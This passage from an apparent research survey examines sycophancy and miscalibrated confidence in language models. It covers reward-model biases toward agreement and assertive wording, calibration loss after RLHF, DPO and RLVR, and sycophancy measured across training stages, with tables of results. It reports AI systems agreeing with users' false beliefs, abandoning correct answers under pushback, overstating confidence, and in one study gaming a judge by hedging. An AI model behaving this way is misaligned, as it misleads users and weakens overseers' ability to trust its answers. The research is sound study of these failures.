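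Claude 2's reward model was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. It scored the sycophantic answer above the correction without an explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the correction with an explanation highest, but on the hardest misconceptions, which Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, it scored the sycophantic answer above that correction 45% of the time.

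The 95% figure is weak evidence that the reward model prefers agreement, because the sycophantic answers gave reasons and the truthful ones did not. The comparison with explained corrections was also uneven, because the researchers picked each sycophantic answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts under an earlier reward model and did not select the truthful answers in the same way. The test shows how a reward model scores very persuasive falsehoods, which are rarer in ordinary training data but are what strong optimisation might produce.

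Crowd-workers also compared the sycophantic answers with the explained corrections, with five people judging each pair. They usually chose the correction, but did so less often as the misconceptions got harder. They had no way to check facts, online or otherwise. They also had no personal reason to enjoy the agreement, because the misconceptions belonged to the users and not to them. When they chose a sycophantic answer, the most likely reason is that it convinced them.

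### Optimising against the reward model

Sharma and colleagues next tested how sycophancy changes when answers are selected, or a model is trained, to score well on Claude 2's reward model. They measured whether the model praised an argument more when the user liked it, answered less accurately when the user suggested a wrong answer, and repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

Using the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 reduced the second and third kinds of sycophancy, including repeated mistakes. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, which used the same reward model, biased praise and repeated mistakes both increased. The starting models and prompts differed, which may explain the discrepancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

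The researchers then made a less sycophantic version of the reward model by placing a request for truthful answers before each conversation. Selecting answers with this version consistently produced less sycophancy than selecting with the original. The original reward model evidently contained information about truthfulness that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

A harder test used a model instructed to be sycophantic. The researchers drew 4,096 answers to each misconception and kept the highest-scoring one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers they kept were sycophantic. A perfect selector, which always chose a truthful answer if there was one, would have kept sycophantic answers in about 25% of cases. So in roughly half the hardest cases, a truthful answer was available but a sycophantic one scored higher.

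### How raters respond to assertive wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo studied confidence instead of agreement in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They gave language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively, and collected 1,500 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crd-workers rated the texts' overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate how many errors the workers missed.

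Workers missed more factual errors in assertive texts than in cautious ones. They also thought that cautious texts contained more errors than texts written without special instructions, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so the experiment did not fully separate tone from length. But the difference in length would justify lower error estimates for the cautious texts, not the higher ones that workers gave.

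Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues caution that they can't tell which caused the other, since people may also perceive good writing as assertive. Another of their tests shows how an overall impression can distort a judgement about facts. They paired some texts with answers to a different request. Workers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though an irrelevant answer can be accurate.

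In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar preference in four public sets of comparisons. They counted "weakeners", such as "maybe", and "strengtheners", such as "I'm certain", in chosen and rejected answers. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Strengtheners appeared in 2.95% of rejected answers and 2.72% of chosen ones.

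These differences are small. Each comparison has one chosen and one rejected answer, so half of all answers were rejected, compared with about 53% of those with weakeners and about 52% of those with strengtheners. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain statements 9% more often than answers with strengtheners. They chose answers with weakeners 9% less often than plain statements and 8% less often than answers with strengtheners. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty. But the counts do not account for correctness, length or quality, so the hedged answers may have been rejected because they were worse. One of the four sets is also described as synthetic, so its choices may not all come from people.

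### When favouring the confident answer is reasonable

A rater who can't check the facts may have good reason to prefer confident answers, because confidence can be a sign of accuracy. Suppose a chatbot gets 70% of dates right, and hedges (writing "possibly 1934" instead of "1934") on 20% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, an unhedged answer is then right 82% of the time and a hedged one only 44%.

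Preference training can remove the pattern that made the bet sensible. If raters reward plain wording, the chatbot may learn to drop its hedges from right and wrong answers alike. Plain answers are then right only 70% of the time, but a rater who still relies on the old pattern will expect them to be right 82% of the time. That rater will keep rewarding plain wording, even though it no longer indicates whether an answer is right.

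Zhou and colleagues tested how well a model's wording indicated whether its answer was right, using four-option multiple-choice questions and nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers that expressed uncertainty. Someone who had to pick an answer would therefore do better to choose the more confident one, but could not rely on it, because confident answers were wrong almost half the time.

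They also ran a game in which people in the United States saw an AI agent's answers to difficult questions about capital cities. Players earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. Each version had 25 players and 50 rounds. In one version, strengtheners accompanied only right answers and weakeners only wrong ones, and players made the correct decision 97% of the time.

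In another version, the agent gave five wrong answers with strengtheners during the first 20 rounds. Only 66% of the answers with strengtheners in those rounds were right, but players relied on 81% of them, which Zhou and colleagues call overreliance. Under the game's scoring, though, the players' reliance may have been reasonable. Relying on an answer that is 66% likely to be right earns 0.32 points on average, while looking it up earns nothing, so a player who couldn't tell which answers were wrong would have done best to rely on all of them.

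Misplaced confidence still did lasting harm. In the final 30 rounds, when the wording again matched accuracy perfectly, these players made the correct decision 86% of the time. Players who had instead seen five right answers with weakeners recovered almost completely, to 98%.

In a separate test with no feedback, players relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as on answers with strengtheners. A model can therefore sound certain just by leaving out expressions of uncertainty.

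### Changing only the stated confidence

The argument that raters can reasonably use confidence as a clue to correctness applies only when they are choosing between different answers. If two responses give the same answer and differ only in how sure they sound, confidence can't help a rater pick the correct answer. The more confident response should score higher if the answer is right and lower if it is wrong.

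Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, ran this test on reward models, without human raters. They used RewardBench, a set of prompts, each with a better, "chosen" answer and a worse, "rejected" one. They added a line to each answer stating a confidence out of 10, drawn at random from 0 to 3 or from 7 to 10. An instruction at the start explained the scale.

The systems they tested included ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, and Tulu 2, a DPO-trained model whose probabilities imply a reward. Without confidence lines, both could usually tell the chosen answers from the rejected ones. When two copies of the same answer differed only in their confidence number, both systems favoured the copy with the higher number, even if the answer was a rejected one. When the better answer had a low number and the worse one a high number, both systems picked the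 worse answer much more often than before. All the other reward models they tested had the same bias, to varying degrees. The bias was weaker without the instruction that explained the confidence scale.

The rest of the text was identical, so length, fluency and quality can't explain the result. But a rejected answer can be poor without being false, as with one prompt that asks how to detail a car. Preference data rarely contains numerical confidence scores, as Leng and colleagues point out, so raters are unlikely to have taught the reward models this preference directly. The models may have generalised from confident wording, or treated a low confidence score as a low grade for the answer.

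In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. They compared answers beginning "The answer is" with the same answers hedged by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Four of the models were recent and ranked near the top of a public leaderboard, and the fifth was an older one from OpenAssistant, based on the DeBERTa model. The questions came from four sets covering school mathematics, academic subjects, trivia and mixed reasoning tasks.

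| Reward model | Favoured the hedged version of a wrong answer (range over four sets) | Accuracy lost when the right answer was hedged (percentage points) | Favoured a user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1–10% | 27.1 | 31% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3–24% | 23.1 | 24% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2–10% | 30.6 | 43% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6–63% | 22.6 | 58% |
| DeBERTa | 27–39% | 9.4 | 63% |

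An ideal reward model would score 100% in the first column of figures and zero in the other two. Instead, the models usually gave a wrong answer a higher score when it sounded confident, though DeBERTa did so less consistently than the Skywork models, and AllenAI-Llama-8B favoured the hedged version more often than the confident one on one of the four sets. The second column shows that the models also chose a plain wrong answer over a right one more often when the right one was hedged, by 22.6 points on average.

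The hedge adds seven words, so length could have affected the results. Fein and colleagues measured length bias separately by expanding correct mathematics solutions from about 170 words to 480. The four recent reward models became less accurate with the longer solutions, while DeBERTa's accuracy rose from 50% to 84%. Yet DeBERTa also penalised hedges, so a bias against longer answers can't be the whole explanation. For the other four, seven extra words seem too few to explain losses of 20 points or more.

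Reducing the penalty for hedging also didn't make the reward models less accurate on average. Fein and colleagues removed a direction in each model's internal representations that distinguished hedged from plain answers. Hedging then lowered accuracy by an average of less than 2 points in every model, while average accuracy on a broader benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

Agreement was harder to remove. The table's last column covers only questions that a reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. Adding a wrong suggestion led it to favour the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers could not reduce this effect without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or making something else worse. DeBERTa's 63% is harder to interpret. Even a *correct* suggestion reduced its accuracy on these questions from 100% to 60%, so any added text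 seems to have disturbed its scores. AllenAI-Llama-8B favoured correct suggestions over 99% of the time and wrong ones 58% of the time, which looks much more like deference.

Zhou and colleagues had earlier tested the same DeBERTa reward model on questions about capital cities, using phrases such as "I think it's" as the responses. The average score was 4.03 for plain phrases, 0.82 for strengtheners and −1.86 for weakeners. If these scores are treated as Bradley-Terry rewards, the gap between plain phrases and weakeners implies odds of about 360 to 1 in favor of plain phrases, far more extreme than the mild preference in the comparison data. However, the responses contained no answers, so they were unlike those a reward model normally scores.

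Language models that act as judges show the same ordering. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that every judge tested, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for expressing certainty or uncertainty, and more heavily for uncertainty. *Olmo 3* used a GPT model to judge some of its preference pairs, so a judge's biases can enter training without any human rater.

### Rewards that do not penalise doubt

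Reward models do not always penalise hedging. On the trivia questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B gave the hedged version of a wrong answer the higher score 63% of the time. It favoured the plain version of a right answer 85% of the time when it ranked the right answer above the wrong one, but only 24% of the time when it ranked the wrong answer higher. This is close to what a good reward model should do. On the mathematics questions, however, it almost always favoured plain answers, whether or not it ranked the right answer higher.

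All these hedged responses still gave an answer. The nearest evidence on answers such as "I don't know" comes from an earlier part of the study by Hosking and colleagues. One group of crowd-workers rated the overall quality of 900 texts, and another marked ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating more than any other error, and much more than a factual mistake did. But these were requests for summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, where a refusal is seldom useful. Raters might be more forgiving of a model that admits it doesn't know an obscure date.

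Developers can also explicitly ask the judge to reward honest doubt. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for producing preference data, includes a guide for scoring whether an answer's confidence fits its correctness. The guide puts correct, confident answers in the same category as answers that contain minor mistakes but specify where they may be wrong. Answers that express doubt without identifying the uncertain part get lower scores. However, a judge with a bias against hedging may not follow such a guide.

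Some scoring methods may even reward hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a training method for image-captioning models in which a judge compares the individual claims in different captions. The method includes a penalty to stop models from gaming the judge by hedging systematically. Such hedging may work because a vague claim is harder to mark as false. The penalty allows some uncertain phrases, with more allowed in longer captions, and each phrase beyond the limit cuts the reward by about 10%.

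## Comparisons before and after training: calibration

If reward models give confident answers higher scores, training on those scores should raise a model's confidence faster than its accuracy. The best-known evidence is a pair of graphs in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report. OpenAI tested the model on part of MMLU, a large set of four-option questions on academic and professional subjects, and used the probability of each answer letter as the model's confidence. Before post-training, the ECE was 0.007, meaning that confidence and accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on average. After post-training, it was 0.074, about ten times as high.

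The graphs compare the model before and after all of post-training, so they don't show which stage made calibration worse. Comparisons between different models are even harder to interpret. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions were right 93% of the time when it gave them a probability of about 0.96, while GPT-3.5's answers were right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. But the two models differ in size and pre-training as well as in tuning.

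### What a change of temperature can repair

Researchers at Anthropic had noticed the problem several months before OpenAI's report. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied base models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the prompt listed the options by letter. A version tuned with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, but a single adjustment largely fixed this on three sets of questions.

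The adjustment changes the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Kadavath and colleagues used a temperature of 2.5. Suppose a tuned model is asked what year a bridge opened, and it gives 97% to 1932 and 3% to 1934. The odds of 32 to 1 become 4 to 1, so the confidence in 1932 falls to 80%. On another two-option question, a confidence of 90% falls to 71%. The model is still more confident in 1932 than in its answer to the other question.

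Rescaling can't add information about which answers are right, so if confidence matches accuracy at both high and low levels afterwards, the tuned model must already have given higher probabilities to the answers that were more often right. In that case, training distorted the probabilities but largely preserved their ranking. Theory predicts that rewards will sharpen a model's probabilities but can't guarantee that the information behind them will survive, as much of it did in this experiment.

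Kadavath and colleagues described the test as a quick experiment and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that a temperature change can't fix. Later work found that a single temperature is often not enough. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that RLHF distorts some predictions more than others. Their method, which sets a separate temperature for each token, improved calibration by roughly 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

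*Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave its answer a probability of exactly 1 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and the smaller GPT-4o mini did so on 45.7%. Changing the temperature cannot separate these tied answers. The paper still achieved a low ECE for GPT-4o, at most 0.048 on any benchmark, by fitting a correction to its probabilities. But a low ECE can leave the answers tied, because it only requires their shared confidence to match their average accuracy.

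Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude to state their confidence in their answers to three sets of questions in *Just Ask for Calibration*. The stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the token probabilities, often with half the ECE. This is further evidence that a tuned model can retain information about its own reliability that its token probabilities don't accurately reflect. The study compares two signals from the same tuned models, so it doesn't show whether tuning made stated confidence better or worse.

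### Whether the ranking survives

Researchers test the ranking directly with a measure called AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect. Halving every confidence of a well-calibrated model would make it underconfident but leave its AUROC unchanged.

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama 2 7B with the chat version, which Meta tuned with RLHF. They collected 12 answers to each of 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, and treated the model as less certain the more its answers differed in meaning. In one condition all 12 answers came from the same wording of the question, and in another they came from six paraphrases.

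| AUROC (%) | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, 12 answers | 87.5 | 79.2 | 77.8 | 68.1 |
| Six wordings, 2 answers each | 88.1 | 83.6 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

The chat version scored 8 to 10 points lower than the base version when only one wording was used. Its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones much better than chance, but tuning seems to have damaged the ranking of its confidence scores as well as their scale. Paraphrasing closed about half the gap and barely changed the base model's score.

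Cox and colleagues conclude that tuning made the model more sensitive to how a question is worded, but their direct measure of this increased only slightly. With two wordings and six answers to each, wording accounted for 34% of the variation in the base model's TriviaQA answers and 38% in the chat model's. A model that ignored wording would score about 17%, so the base model was already sensitive to it.

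Part of the lower AUROC may also come from the method. If a tuned model repeats itself 99% of the time on one question and 99.9% of the time on another, 12 answers to either question will usually be identical, and the test won't detect the difference. Raising the temperature at which the model writes its answers would reveal more variation, but when Cox and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5, accuracy fell even though AUROC improved. Paraphrasing improved AUROC without reducing accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues avoided the loss of accuracy because they only rescaled the probabilities they read from the model, which doesn't change its most likely answer.

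### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO

The Llama 2 comparison can't separate the effect of preference training from that of the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before it. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose a theory of which training stages should preserve calibration, and test it on questions without listed options.

The probability of a single string is a poor measure of a model's confidence, because the same answer can be worded in several ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues instead sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers give 1932 as the year a bridge opened, the confidence is 70%. A model is calibrated over meanings if its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence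 is 70%, and likewise at other confidence levels. The team ran over 650 experiments with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions.

Base models that answered directly, in a few words or a sentence, were well calibrated in nearly all the experiments. The smallest were about as well calibrated as the largest. Tuned models were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident.

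The explanation starts from the proper scoring rule used in pre-training. Suppose a base model gives 70% to its favoured answer on a group of questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the training error. If this adjustment is easy to learn, long training should already have taught it to the model. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its error. Extending this result to real models is a conjecture, which their experiments support. The conjecture requires that the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how its answers will be distributed.

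SFT uses the same scoring rule as pre-training, so the theory predicts it will preserve calibration. RLHF, DPO and RLVR have other objectives, so the theory gives no reason to expect them to preserve calibration, but it doesn't rule that out.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this prediction on three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: the base model, one after SFT, and one after both SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Because the last two versions differ only in DPO, this is more direct evidence that preference training harms calibration than any comparison of a base model with a finished chatbot. However, it comes from a single small model.

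The case for SFT is less secure because the theory assumes that test questions resemble the training data and that training stops before the model starts memorising its examples. SFT on a small set of examples may not meet either condition. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite an earlier analysis attributing miscalibration mainly to synthetic training data and instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests.

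In Olmo 3, SFT also removed more diversity from the model's outputs than DPO did. That doesn't contradict the Mistral result. A model that stops giving wrong answers becomes less varied and more accurate, and its calibration worsens only if its confidence rises more than its accuracy.

Base models became underconfident on mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step. For example, a model might reach the right answer in 30 of 50 attempts at a school problem and give various wrong answers in the other 20. Its confidence would be only 60%, yet the most common answer to problems like this is almost always right. Tuned models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on school mathematics, but they were overconfident on a harder set made up mostly of competition problems.

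*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, before and after fine-tuning and found no consistent change in calibration across nine benchmarks. This counts against the claim that any further training makes a model overconfident. It is weaker evidence about preference training, because "fine-tuning" can refer to many kinds of training.

### Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards

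RLVR removes human preferences from the reward, but it can still make a model overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) first tested existing models on problems from American mathematics competitions. All had an ECE above 0.3, and they often assigned high confidence to wrong answers. These figures are not comparable with GPT-4's 0.074 on MMLU, because the competition problems are much harder.

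They then trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, in its non-reasoning mode, with a common RLVR algorithm. During training, they tested it on AIME 2024, another mathematics competition, with eight attempts at each problem. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Ordinary ECE can fall simply because a model gets more answers right, so they tracked overconfidence with a version that counts only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeds accuracy. This measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

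Most of the overconfidence therefore predated this training. The starting model had already gone through post-training, so those earlier stages may have caused part of it. The increase was measured in one model on one small set of problems.

The model's confidence also became more uniform. Its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the typical deviation from the average shrank from about 8 percentage points to 3. A user who saw the confidence scores would find it harder to pick out doubtful answers, although small differences could still be informative.

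Rewarding only correctness can lead a model to put all its probability on a single solution, but it doesn't have to. A model that divides its answers among several correct solutions earns the same reward as one that always gives the same correct solution. Ma and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they offer a proof that this collapse is inevitable unless the training includes a term that rewards variety. The versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to RLVR avoided most of this collapse. As a remedy, Ma and colleagues propose rewarding reasoning and stated confidence separately.

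### The chat format and a model's own answers

A chatbot differs from its base model in prompt format as well as training. Its prompts use a chat template, a set of markers that separates the user's messages from the assistant's. To measure the two effects separately, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six base models on MMLU, then tested the tuned version of each with a plain prompt and with the chat template. They used the model's probability for each answer letter as its confidence.

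| ECE on MMLU | Base model | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

On average, tuning raised the ECE by 0.13, and the chat template added another 0.03. The tuned models were more accurate than the base models, by about 5 percentage points with the template. But their average Brier score worsened from 0.15 to 0.23, so the gain in accuracy did not make up for the distorted probabilities.

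The damage to calibration varied widely. With the template, the ECE rose by 0.05 in the larger Llama model and by 0.36 in the smaller Gemma model. The experiment measures all of post-training as one step, so it can't show whether SFT, preference training or reinforcement learning caused the difference.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether the source of an answer affects a tuned model's confidence in it. They placed the same answer either in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. When the answer was in the assistant's message, the confidence that the model stated as a percentage was 18 points higher, and the probability it assigned to "true" when asked whether the answer was correct was 16 points higher. When the model instead chose from seven phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers,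 the difference was 27 points.

The effect also appeared in GPT-5.2, with differences of 8 points for the probability of "true", 11 for percentages and 22 for phrases. In the open models, it extended beyond multiple-choice questions, with average differences ranging from about 8 to 20 points on school mathematics, common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options.

A model that simply deferred to the user would show the opposite result, with higher confidence in the user's answers. The researchers suggest that a tuned model treats having given an answer as a sign that it had good grounds for it. That would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer freely, but the researchers put every option in the assistant's message in turn, including ones the model would not have chosen.

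The test is also a weak check for sycophancy because the user only supplied an answer, without claiming to believe it or arguing for it. The prompts also differed in wording, with one asking about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". The test did not compare training stages, so the effect may not come from preference training.

Moving the answer into the user's message improved calibration. The average ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.43 for stated percentages and from 0.50 to 0.24 for phrases. The base models had averaged 0.39 and 0.34, so the tuned models were now better calibrated than the base models for phrases. Some of the apparent damage from tuning therefore depends on how the researcher asks for confidence.

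### From probabilities to expressed doubt

A model that assigns 97% probability to option B could still write "I think it's B, but I'm not certain", so a multiple-choice test may be a poor measure of the doubt a chatbot expresses.

Zhou and colleagues found support for this objection when they tested whether raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities, would make models' wording suitably cautious. Even at the maximum temperature, the models still expressed certainty more often than doubt.

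The objection does less to weaken the general claim that tuning harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found overconfidence in tuned models without using multiple-choice questions or reading token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked base and tuned models to state their confidence. With the chat template, the tuned models were worse calibrated here too. Their average ECE was 0.61 for percentages, compared with 0.39 for the base models, and 0.50 for phrases, compared with 0.34.

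These stated-confidence errors look larger than they would in ordinary use, because the models also had to rate the three wrong options. A model that gave every option 80% confidence would have an ECE of 0.55, even if it would have chosen the right one. The confidences for the four options should add up to 100%, but for answers in the assistant's message their sum averaged between about 198% and 315%, depending on the measure. This inconsistency is a different problem from being too sure of a chosen answer. It may help explain why Tian and colleagues found stated confidence more reliable.

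Asking for a percentage also prompts a model to estimate its uncertainty, which an ordinary question does not. To test the critics' claim about prose, researchers would need to count the hedges in ordinary answers and check whether those answers are right, both just before and just after preference training.

Even without preference training, a language model can fail to reject the available answers when all of them are wrong. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Their 52-billion-parameter base model chose it too rarely, and both accuracy and calibration got worse. Five worked examples in the prompt did not solve the problem.

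## Comparisons before and after training: sycophancy

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of small open models whose developers released a version from every major training stage. It found that the models were already about as sycophantic before preference training as after it. This challenges researchers' frequent claim that sycophancy comes from preference training, because raters and reward models sometimes favour agreement.

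The three model families were SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), Olmo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion), which starts from the base version of Llama 3.1. Preference training used DPO for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, and a related method, anchored preference optimisation (APO), for SmolLM3. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 then went through RLVR. The final SmolLM3 is a blend of the preference-trained version and another version of the model.

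### Three tests at every stage

Yang and colleagues used three published tests, which cover facts, opinions and personal advice.

SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer. The models answered 500 school mathematics questions and 500 medical questions, and GPT-5.5 wrote rebuttals to their answers. Each rebuttal to a correct answer proposed a specific wrong one and came in four strengths: a bare assertion, a claim to be an expert, a supporting argument, and a citation of an invented journal article. The model saw each rebuttal once after its own answer and once before the question in a fresh conversation. The score is the share of rebuttals to correct answers that made the model switch to a wrong one.

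In Anthropic's opinion test, a user gives a short autobiography that includes a view on politics, philosophy or language research, then asks which of two positions the model supports. The score is the share of clear answers that agree with the user, so a model unaffected by the user's view would score about 50%.

ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, which means protecting the user's self-image. Its prompts include requests for advice and Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly and the community decided that they had. GPT-4o judged whether each response validated the user's feelings, avoided direct guidance, or accepted the user's framing of the problem.

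| Sycophancy score (%) | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval, Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions, Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
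| ELEPHANT, Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged, so the score rose by an average of only 0.3 points over all nine.

Yang and colleagues also report that the SFT versions scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained versions. This ratio understates the effect of the later stages because it is measured from zero, while the neutral score on the opinion test is 50%. Tülu 3 was 34.8 points above neutral after SFT and 42.0 points above after DPO, so SFT accounts for 83% of the excess rather than 92%. For Olmo 3, the SFT version had only 68% of the final model's excess.

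Most of the remaining excess in Olmo 3 came from RLVR, which raised its score on opinions by 11.7 points, compared with 2.2 for DPO. This is surprising, because checking answers with a program should not reward agreement. The theory predicts less agreement only on claims that a program can check, so the rise on opinions doesn't contradict it. But nobody has explained the rise, and RLVR added only 1.5 points in Tülu 3.

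### How far to trust the base-model scores

The case against SFT depends on the base models' scores, which are the least reliable numbers in the table. In ELEPHANT, a judge found that only 15% to 48% of the base models' responses were both coherent and relevant, and the table counts only those.

Even so, the rise at SFT is too large for broken answers alone to explain. People answering the same requests for advice validated the user's feelings in 19% of responses and avoided direct guidance in 19%. After SFT, the models validated feelings in 65% to 84% of responses and avoided direct guidance in 87% to 90%.

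SycEval, by contrast, shows lower scores after SFT than before it. Here the prompt may have inflated the base models' scores. Base models don't use a chat format, so they received the conversation as plain text, which ended with "Revised Answer:" when the rebuttal followed the model's own answer. A model that continues text plausibly would tend to change its answer after those words, regardless of the rebuttal. SmolLM3 was also trained on reasoning between pre-training and SFT. Its score rose from 24.5% after that stage to 53.4% after SFT, so whether SFT made it more or less sycophantic depends on which earlier version it is compared with.

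SycEval has another weakness that affects every stage. It counts only questions that a model first answers correctly, and that set changes as the model learns. When a version answers more questions correctly, the set may include some that it knows less well, and it may abandon its answers to those more easily.

DPO also had some large effects that don't show in the averages. The ELEPHANT score in the table combines four measures and leaves out two from the Reddit posts. One of these is how often a model avoids giving direct guidance to people whom the forum had judged to be at fault. DPO raised this rate from 66% to 84% in Olmo 3 and from 67% to 83% in Tülu 3. Olmo 3 improved on the other measure, accepting the poster's framing 71% of the time after DPO, down from 88%. If the average includes these two measures and a third that the score omits, the framing of the advice requests, DPO raises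 it by 1.2 points in Olmo 3 and 1.5 in Tülu 3. The average effect is still small, but the kind of sycophancy changed in Olmo 3, which became more likely to question a user's premises and less likely to tell the user what to do.

### Looking for the source in the training data

To find out why sycophancy appears when it does, Yang and colleagues scored the training data. They first gave each final model 450 prompts from the opinion test, ending each prompt once with the option that agreed with the user and once with the other. They then averaged the difference between the model's internal activations in the two cases to get a direction associated with agreement.

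They tested this direction by adding it to the models' activations while the models answered 20 users who held plausible but mistaken beliefs. A judge's sycophancy score, out of 100, rose from 23 to 50 for SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 for Tülu 3. For Olmo 3 it went from 27 to 28, well within the margin of error, although subtracting the direction lowered the score by 11 points.

The researchers then measured how strongly each training example activated the direction. SFT data and preference data scored about the same in SmolLM3. Preference data scored slightly higher in Olmo 3 and slightly lower in Tülu 3. But SFT used 7 times as many examples as preference training in Tülu 3, 17 times as many in Olmo 3 and 43 times as many in SmolLM3. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family were also SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model's exposure to sycophancy may be greatest during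 SFT.

This is weaker evidence than the tests of behaviour. The average score of the examples is relevant to SFT, but preference training depends on the difference within each pair. The chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families, so the preference data pushed the models along this direction even where its average score was low. The number of examples also doesn't reliably show their influence, since a stage with fewer examples can still change a model a lot. The direction may partly reflect a cheerful tone, because the highest-scoring datasets tended to contain words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun".

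A deeper problem is that larger models wrote a sizable part of the SFT data, and those models had already been through preference training. If they learned to agree from human raters and passed the habit on through their answers, preference training would be the original cause even though the small models picked up the habit during SFT. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. As a first check, they scored a public set of human preference data, which activated the direction less than either the SFT data or the preference data did. This result is evidence about the text people prefer in that set, but not about what the larger models had learned.

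### Sycophancy from pairs that do not contain it

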